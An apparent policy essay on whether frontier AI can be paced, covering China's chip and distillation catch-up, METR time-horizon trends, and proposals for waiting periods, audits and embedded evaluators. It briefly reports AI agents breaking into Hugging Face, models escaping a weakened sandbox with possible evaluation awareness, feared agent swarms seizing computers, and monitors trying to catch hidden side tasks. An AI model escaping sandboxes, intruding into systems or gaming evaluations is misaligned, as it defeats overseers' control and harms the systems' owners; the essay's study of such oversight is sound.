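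The hardest machine to replace is ASML's, which prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had built a prototype and hoped to produce working chips by 2028 or 2030. Transformer noted that the report could be propaganda, and that ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to mass production. China may go faster than ASML did, because it has hired former ASML engineers and knows that the method works.

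Most Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by early 2025 whose hardware was public, two were trained on Chinese chips. But Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on its own specialised chips. If that is true, a well-funded developer can already train a large model without Nvidia, though perhaps not as cheaply.

### Copying without importing anything

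Distillation needs only access to a stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 16 billion tokens. Large models are pretrained on trillions, so the exchanges would add little general knowledge. But they could substantially improve a model's ability to write code, use tools and reason through problems, which developers otherwise have to build through expensive reinforcement learning.

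A lab that copies a stronger model still needs a good model of its own to start from, and that model learns mainly what the stronger one already does. The lab also has to wait for access to the stronger model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it kept the model from most would-be copiers as well as most would-be hackers. A release gate can therefore slow foreign labs' copying, which chip controls barely hinder.

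Stealing the weights would give the follower the whole model at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. There is no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, but a state that had done so would have no reason to announce it. In the nearest confirmed case, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China.

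### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China held about 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Across the range of the smuggling estimate, China's share would be about 7 to 13 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese developers generally confirm that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's chief executive has called the chip controls the main barrier to Chinese progress, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. A developer in that position may have enough chips to train one good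 model but too few to run the experiments that would improve the next.

A ninefold or tenfold disadvantage in computing power ought to produce a large gap in capability, but the published estimates are mostly small:

- Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models overall.
- The UK's AI Security Institute finds a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.
- Amodei puts China six to twelve months behind.

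These estimates measure different things. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, though many of the best are, and a Chinese company may keep its strongest model private. Epoch AI's figure covers general ability, measured by a mix of benchmarks. Developers can prepare for well-known benchmarks, and distillation transfers the kind of answer that benchmarks reward. Long cyber tasks are harder to prepare for, which may be why the institute's range extends higher.

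The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured from. A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview on 9 October 2026 would be four months behind the first public release of a model in that class and six months behind Anthropic's announcement in April. The gap would be longer still if measured from the end of training. Amodei knows what his company has not released, so his estimate may include progress that outsiders cannot see. He also wants firm chip controls, which are easier to justify if there is a lead worth defending.

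### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the leader trains a model with *k* times as much computing power as the follower has for the same purpose. The follower's computing power grows by a factor of *c* each year, and better algorithms make each operation *e* times as effective. Its effective compute therefore grows by *e* × *c* a year, and it reaches the leader's old level when (*e* × *c*)ᵗ = *k*, or after

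*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*e* × *c*) years.

China's 9 percent share suggests a *k* of about 10, since the rest of the world has about ten times as much. If the follower's computing power doubles every year and algorithms become three times as efficient, catching up takes

ln(10) / ln(3 × 2) ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. With a sixfold gain in efficiency it takes about 11 months. Estimates of the yearly gain go as high as sixtyfold, and even then the follower would need nearly six months. If a shortage of chips for experiments held the follower's own gain to twofold, and it could not copy the leader's methods, it would need about 20.

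The formula can also be used to calculate the shortfall in computing power from the lag. The table gives the shortfall that would produce each lag if nothing else mattered, again assuming that the follower's computing power doubles every year.

| Lag | Shortfall if algorithms improve threefold a year | Shortfall if they improve sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| **4 months** | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| **7 months** | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
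| **12 months** | 6 times | 12 times |

A four-month lag would imply that the follower had about half the leader's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold shortage. The top of Amodei's range fits a tenfold shortage quite well, even if the follower copied nothing, as long as algorithms improve quickly.

The lags may look shorter than they are because outsiders compare release dates. Adding two months, as in the Mythos example, would turn four months into six, but even this implies a shortfall of only about 2.4 to 3.5 times. Copying probably explains much of the rest. A follower that distils a stronger model, or reads how a rival solved a problem, skips work that would require chips under the formula.

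The gap between individual Chinese and American developers may also be smaller than tenfold. The national totals include chips used to recommend videos and answer customers' questions, and American developers have to share their country's chips. A Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one training run, and rents Blackwells abroad for part of it, could be much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest. The traces in the six Chinese models make this more plausible.

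With the first set of assumptions, the model also gives a rough idea of what the leaks are worth. Without smuggled chips, China would have had a third less computing power, and *k* would have been 15 instead of 10. That would have added

ln(1.5) / ln(6) ≈ 0.23 years,

or a little under three months, to the lag. Smuggling on this scale helps China, but it does not cancel the controls. Even a perfect ban on smuggling would have bought the United States only a few months.

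The gap widens each year that the leader's computing power grows faster than the follower's. If the leader's triples in a year while the follower's doubles, the ratio between them, *k*, rises from 10 to 15 and the lag from 15 months to 18, even if smuggling doesn't change. On this reasoning, limits on memory and chipmaking tools may eventually matter more than any single decision about the H20 or H200, because they affect how fast China can add chips each year.

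The model leaves out a great deal. Capability may not rise smoothly with effective compute, and a shortage of chips can push researchers to find more efficient methods. If they publish those methods, as DeepSeek often has, leading developers with ten times the chips can use them too. The controls may therefore speed up American developers somewhat by pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient.

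### A brake or a longer lead?

The chip controls do not take chips away from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and may leave them with more when chips are scarce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues for tighter limits on the ground that a chip sold to an adversary is one that an American company cannot have.

Adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to China's stock at the end of 2025 would have raised its computing power by about 30 percent and, in the model above, brought it nearly two months closer to the leaders. The same chips would have added about 3 percent to the rest of the world's stock, worth about six days of progress. Denying China the chips slows it noticeably and speeds the leaders at the frontier very slightly.

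A wider lead could still make American developers, or their government, more willing to accept a delay. The controls also keep computing power from developers whose models lack strong safeguards, which is valuable whether or not the leading developers slow down.

It is easier to check whether companies have used their lead over China for safety, because there have been few long delays. The clearest example is Anthropic's postponement of a training run by at least six weeks, which would use up about a third of a four-month lead or an eighth of a twelve-month one. OpenAI paused training twice after security failures involving its own models, and would probably have had to do so even with no lead. For most of the period since October 2022, the leading companies used their advantage in chips to train stronger models sooner.

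American developers had an understandable reason not to slow down. As a group they lead China, but each has only a short lead over the others, if it has one. Anthropic could fall behind Google in the time it takes a Chinese company to catch up with either of them, so a wider gap with China does little to protect a company that slows down alone.

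## Do the brakes keep up with capability growth?

The faster models improve, the more a six-week wait sets a developer back and the more dated a law is by the time officials can enforce it. Researchers measure the speed of improvement in several ways. They agree fairly well about tasks that a computer can grade, but much less about what the trend means for real work or for danger.

### The length of task a model can finish

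The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

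The 80 percent horizon is a stricter standard and much shorter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent and one hour at 80 percent. Which number matters depends on the danger. A 50 percent success rate is enough for an attacker who can try a break-in ten times, but a company that wants a model to do research unsupervised needs a higher rate, because otherwise somebody would have to find and repair the failures.

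METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, gives a figure of about 3.5 months because the estimate depends on which models are counted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, gives four months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*d*, which is 3.3 for seven months, 8 for four months and about 17 for 89 days. Over two years, doubling every 89 days produces more than four times as much growth as doubling every four months.

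Cyber capability may have grown even faster. The AI Security Institute's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. If that had doubled every four months, the best model of April 2026 would have reached a little under 50 minutes, but by then Mythos Preview was completing the institute's eight-hour tasks. The institute has too few eight-hour tasks to estimate a new doubling time, but the result is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of four months.

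METR's measure has a similar limit. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Todd had estimated a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview from its scores on other tests, but METR's longest task took people 30 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on its results on a few long ones, so one lucky success can change it a lot.

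METR published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5, but one step on a verbal scale is not enough to calculate a trend.

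Almost ten months passed between METR's two revisions. At four months per doubling, the models improved by 2.4 doublings while METR was extending the range of capability it could measure.

### A straight line on the index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Anthropic's AECI is based on, drew on 37 benchmarks when Todd wrote about it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead. A two-point lead on the index is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at a particular dangerous task.

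The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of it shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Fourteen points a year then gives a doubling time of

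12 × 5/14 ≈ 4.3 months,

and OpenAI's figure gives about 3.7. This fits METR's four months well. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced at a fairly constant speed for about two years. This is compatible with the finding that Anthropic's own models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, since Anthropic started behind. Todd noted in spring that Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. He suspected that Anthropic was either catching up or had made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat every time. Anthropic's later internal models have made a one-time jump a less likely explanation.

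### Governance measured in doublings

Four months is a reasonable working estimate of the doubling time, so a governance step that takes *m* months spans *m*/4 doublings. The table also shows the result for a doubling time of 89 days.

| Step | Time taken | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with research** | 14 days | 0.1 | 0.2 |
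| **Anthropic's delay to its next training run** | Six weeks | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| **Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report to METR's review of it** | 2.4 months | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **One Risk Report to the next** | 3 to 6 months | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.1 |
| **Version 2 to version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy** | 16 months | 4 | 5.5 |
| **Illinois's frontier law, from signature to the first audits in 2028** | About 18 months | 4.5 | 6.2 |
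| **End of the AI Diffusion Rule to its replacement** | 18 months | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| **EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement powers** | 24 months | 6 | 8.2 |

Six doublings multiply the horizon by 64. If the best model could do 15-minute tasks when the EU's Act entered into force, the best model two years later could do 16-hour tasks. A rival that kept working through the six-week delay would lengthen its horizon by only about 27 percent.

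The conversion is most useful for descriptions of a particular model, such as a test suite or a Risk Report. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Its review of the August report came out on 5 November and covered the models of 15 July, almost a full doubling earlier. At this speed, outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning but cannot tell the public whether its newest model is safe.

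The number of capability doublings since a rule was written is a poor guide to whether the rule is out of date. A duty to keep novices from getting help with a pathogen applies to weak and strong models alike. The European Commission can now question developers about the models of 2026, although legislators wrote the EU AI Act with those of 2023 in mind. The Act's compute threshold does become dated as models improve, but most of its duties do not. Faster rule-making would not always have made the brakes stronger, either. Anthropic took four doublings to replace version 2 of its scaling policy, and the replacement dropped the promise to pause, so a quicker rewrite would only have removed that promise sooner.

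Doubling task length also doesn't double the danger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, but no measure of AI guarantees that each extra point or doubling adds the same amount of ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may not help a would-be attacker, while the next doubling could let a model finish an intrusion that it previously stopped halfway through.

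What the table does give is an idea of how early somebody has to start. Say that a capability becomes dangerous when models can do a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work. A government that needs 24 months to write and enforce a rule would have to begin when models can do tasks of

160/2⁶ = 2.5 hours.

At that point the danger would look remote, and officials would have to act on a forecast. A company that can switch on a prepared safeguard in a month could wait until models reached about 135 hours, as long as it could measure them.

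OpenAI's cyber ratings show how short the time between two thresholds can be. In February 2026, it launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, about seven months (1.7 doublings) later. OpenAI gave the February rating as a precaution, so the model may not quite have reached the High level, in which case the real interval was shorter. A company reporting every six months might have published only one report in that time.

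### The models outsiders cannot see

Most of these measurements describe publicly available models, but developers have stronger ones. METR's study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. The first was therefore at least three months old when METR published the study on 5 November, long enough for about 0.8 doublings.

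No developer regularly publishes how long its best model runs inside the company before release, but a few cases give a rough range. The nine-week wait for a public model of Mythos Preview's class lasted about half a doubling time, or roughly a whole one if counted from February, as Amodei does. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and customers waiting for it got a newer model about two months later. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described that newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model.

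The gap also involves computing power, because a public test on a modest budget will understate what the same model can do for its maker. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. His figure is a guess, but the companies surely do use more. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth reached about $23,000.

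Few gates apply early enough to cover this period. The main exceptions are OpenAI's safety review before employees use a model, its safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind's review of large-scale internal use when a model reaches its AI research capability levels. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a tenth of the doubling time. No government requires developers to get approval at this stage.

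The other gates act at release, when the developer may already be using a stronger model to work on the next generation. Delaying release without limiting internal use widens the gap between public and internal models, because the internal ones keep improving. A delay still keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, which was the purpose of the Mythos delay, but release gates do very little to address the worry that AI will speed up AI research.

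### Do the rules have longer than this?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the time-horizon charts badly mislead people about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if real work followed the same curve with a delay, it would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. That delay would give rule-makers most of the time they needed for the EU's AI Act.

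Naam doubts that the delay is fixed. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap is widening. Part of the gap may come from how people time tasks. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in a familiar field might be up to ten times faster. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools, though he says his conclusions barely depend on this.

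The same data look less reassuring at a lower standard of reliability. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the success rates understate the improvement.

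Epoch AI reached a conclusion closer to Naam's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. A company outside the industry, with messier records and no AI specialists, would probably get even less out of the models, which is one reason to expect adoption to trail the benchmarks.

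This gives governments more time in some fields than in others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a break-in, which either succeeds or fails. Models are therefore strongest at the kind of task attackers can use them for. Replacing a research team requires choosing good questions and noticing weak results, and the November evidence suggests that this will take longer. Rules about cyberattacks are probably late already, but rules about fully automated research may not be.

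The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' computing budgets that they can no longer scale it up cheaply. The essay adds that the slowdown would also come soon if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer while answering. Beyond 2030, further growth in computing power would cost trillions of dollars. People who expect a long wait for human-level AI often argue that if it does not arrive during the present building boom, many years of smaller improvements could follow.

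If capabilities doubled every seven months, the 24 months of the EU's AI Act would span 3.4 doublings and Anthropic's delay only 0.2. A slowdown in capability growth makes slow laws more adequate, but it also makes a short pause less of a sacrifice. No slowdown had appeared in METR's November results on tasks that a computer can check, or in OpenAI's version of the index.

Limited funding may be the strongest brake on that trend. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in spending on compute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress would slow when investment slowed. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, reads Anthropic's data very differently and extrapolates them to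 nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027, before Illinois's first audits.

Safeguards improve too, sometimes quickly. Between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, the escape rate in Anthropic's weakened sandbox fell nearly sevenfold, though evaluation awareness may account for some of the drop. Stronger models can also make better monitors. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and tried to spot a hidden side task. Its success rate depended on the two models' relative strength, so monitoring need not fall behind if a developer upgrades its monitors along with its models. The newest internal model is harder to monitor, because its developer can use either an older, weaker model or a copy of the new one, which may share whatever fault the monitor is supposed to catch.

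## What would legally required or coordinated pacing add?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, each decided alone when to stop and restart, and neither could count on its rivals to do the same. A law could take that decision partly away from the companies, while an agreement between companies would leave it with them but reduce the disadvantage of waiting. People inside the leading companies proposed both between June and November 2026.

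### The proposals, from June to November

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, proposes regulating frontier AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency, or private organisations that it licenses, would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's accompanying framework would also require developers to hire at least one independent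 evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws because he thought the risks were too poorly defined for anything stricter.

The June proposal focused on release, so it would have done little about a model that only its developer used. The next month, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow development, but not for an immediate slowdown.

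By September Amodei wanted the slowdown too. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

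His essay of 30 November turned this into five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out:

- **Risk assessments:** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Tests and audits:** A government agency or licensed third party would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
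- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- **A waiting period:** For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.
- **Capability thresholds:** A qualified agency would set levels that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power but proposes no values.

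The rules would cover only frontier companies, and states could still pass stricter ones in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which restricts the speed of development, it would restrict the level of intelligence a model may reach.

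OpenAI would base its thresholds mainly on perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one in two improves the score to 2. The score also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a 2 at one company may not be equivalent to a 2 at another. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

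To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor the model reliably. This is a sensible first test, since OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, so it is vaguer on enforcement than OpenAI's 2023 text. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

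### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies had already pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic did so in September, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI soon afterwards. The evaluators are supposed to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

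The case for evaluators with inside access is that readers cannot tell from a company's own reports what it left out. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can talk to staff and read internal records is much more likely to notice an omission.

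In practice, evaluators have had less access than employees. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this largely to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to do. Evaluators also have less authority than the bank supervisors they are compared to. A bank supervisor reports to an agency with legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement and had to accept redactions in its published study. A law could give evaluators a right to see the material and a regulator to report it to in confidence. It would also apply to companies that have made no such pledge.

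### Fourteen days

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this commitment an experiment (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) and may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

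Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. As worded, the commitment also does not cover ordinary product work, and researchers can keep using older models for anything. It will sometimes be hard to tell which research is exempt. For example, a method for catching faulty training tasks makes a model safer, but it probably makes the next one more capable too.

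The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it is used to help build another. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert probing, but not for a review like METR's of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which took about ten weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days might be long enough for that kind of review.

### How much time a wait buys

Researchers can keep working with the previous model during a wait, so they lose less than its full length. Suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the researchers get through only as much work as the new model would have let them do in *w*/*r* days, so each generation loses

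*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

The table applies this to four generations of six months each, or two years of development at the normal pace.

| Wait per generation | If all work stopped | If the new model doubles research speed | If it makes research 25 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 56 days | 28 days | 11 days |
| **60 days** | 240 days | 120 days | 48 days |
| **90 days** | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |

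The last column is probably the most realistic for now. In October, AI was increasing Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 in total, so a single new model is unlikely to double it. If each new model increases the pace by 25 percent, even a 90-day wait gains only 18 days per generation, and gaining a full year would take about 20 generations.

More elaborate simulations give somewhat longer delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer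 wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. They point out that Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and that his waiting period would not provide it.

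A recurring wait is shorter than Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, but its effect is not small by comparison, because it applies to every later model and limits how quickly one improved model can help produce another. Lifland estimates that the postponement, with research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

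That limit would matter far more if AI development became much faster. If the newest model could build its successor in seven days and no older model could, there would be about 52 generations a year without a wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and five or six with a 60-day wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it has little effect on today's six-month cycle but would have a large effect on the runaway process he is worried about.

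### Checking that a company has waited

Nobody outside a company can see which model its researchers are using. To address this, the researcher annawang's post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes registering models with an auditor. Before using a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) internally, the developer would send the auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. annawang would start with 10 days and perhaps work up to 90, because some problems appear only when many agents work together or on long tasks.

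The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rule with a series of small steps, provided that the tests can detect the accumulated improvement. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

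annawang would let the developer go on training a checkpoint during its wait. If training had to stop as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the halt and could produce a larger jump afterwards.

A hash proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but it cannot reveal a copy that the developer never reported. The auditor also needs records of what is running on the company's computers, and some way to know that they are complete. Embedded evaluators would be most useful here, because they could compare the records with what employees say they are doing. They would also have to judge whether a supposed safety project was really capability research.

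### What rivals would have to agree on

Companies could agree to a common delay without an act of Congress, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Shared safety standards are easier to defend than a shared limit on the rate of progress. The Justice Department could announce that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but that would not stop a private lawsuit. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

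A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would largely avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitors. It would also address much of Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause, which was that a careful company would fall behind careless ones. Altman and Brockman complain of the same difficulty, saying that OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

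Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research than rely on capability thresholds. A regulator applying a threshold has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and he doubts that the science can settle disputes about that. A limit on computing power avoids that judgement, and inspectors can check compliance by counting chips and monitoring electricity use. But they would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, which uses the same chips, and the limit would restrain companies less as algorithms improved. It would also restrict harmless research.

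### The talks with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Axios reported that in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, which could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither has agreed to slow development or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

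The political starting point for coordination is poor. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the chip controls. Keeping them might give Beijing a reason to bargain, but it also supports the newspaper's accusation.

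Any agreement would need verification that did not rely on trust. Large training runs require many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. A waiting period before a new model is used would be harder to verify, because a data centre looks much the same whichever model it is running. A first agreement with China would therefore be easier to check if it covered large training runs.

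How much the United States needs an agreement depends on how Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held finished models back for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

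Delaying internal research gives weaker protection because it does not hold back finished models. If the delay set American progress back four months and China kept its full speed, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to two and a half. China would probably slow somewhat too, because it would have fewer American advances to copy. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

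That supports a slowdown of months, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then slowly.

### Can the regulator be trusted?

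Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also complains, Freedom Bunker reports, that regulation for companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out.

Amodei has addressed the first problem in principle. In June he called for protection against political favouritism, and in November for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A bill would still have to settle who appoints the regulator. Lifland expects disputed judgements whatever the process, but prefers a government veto to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

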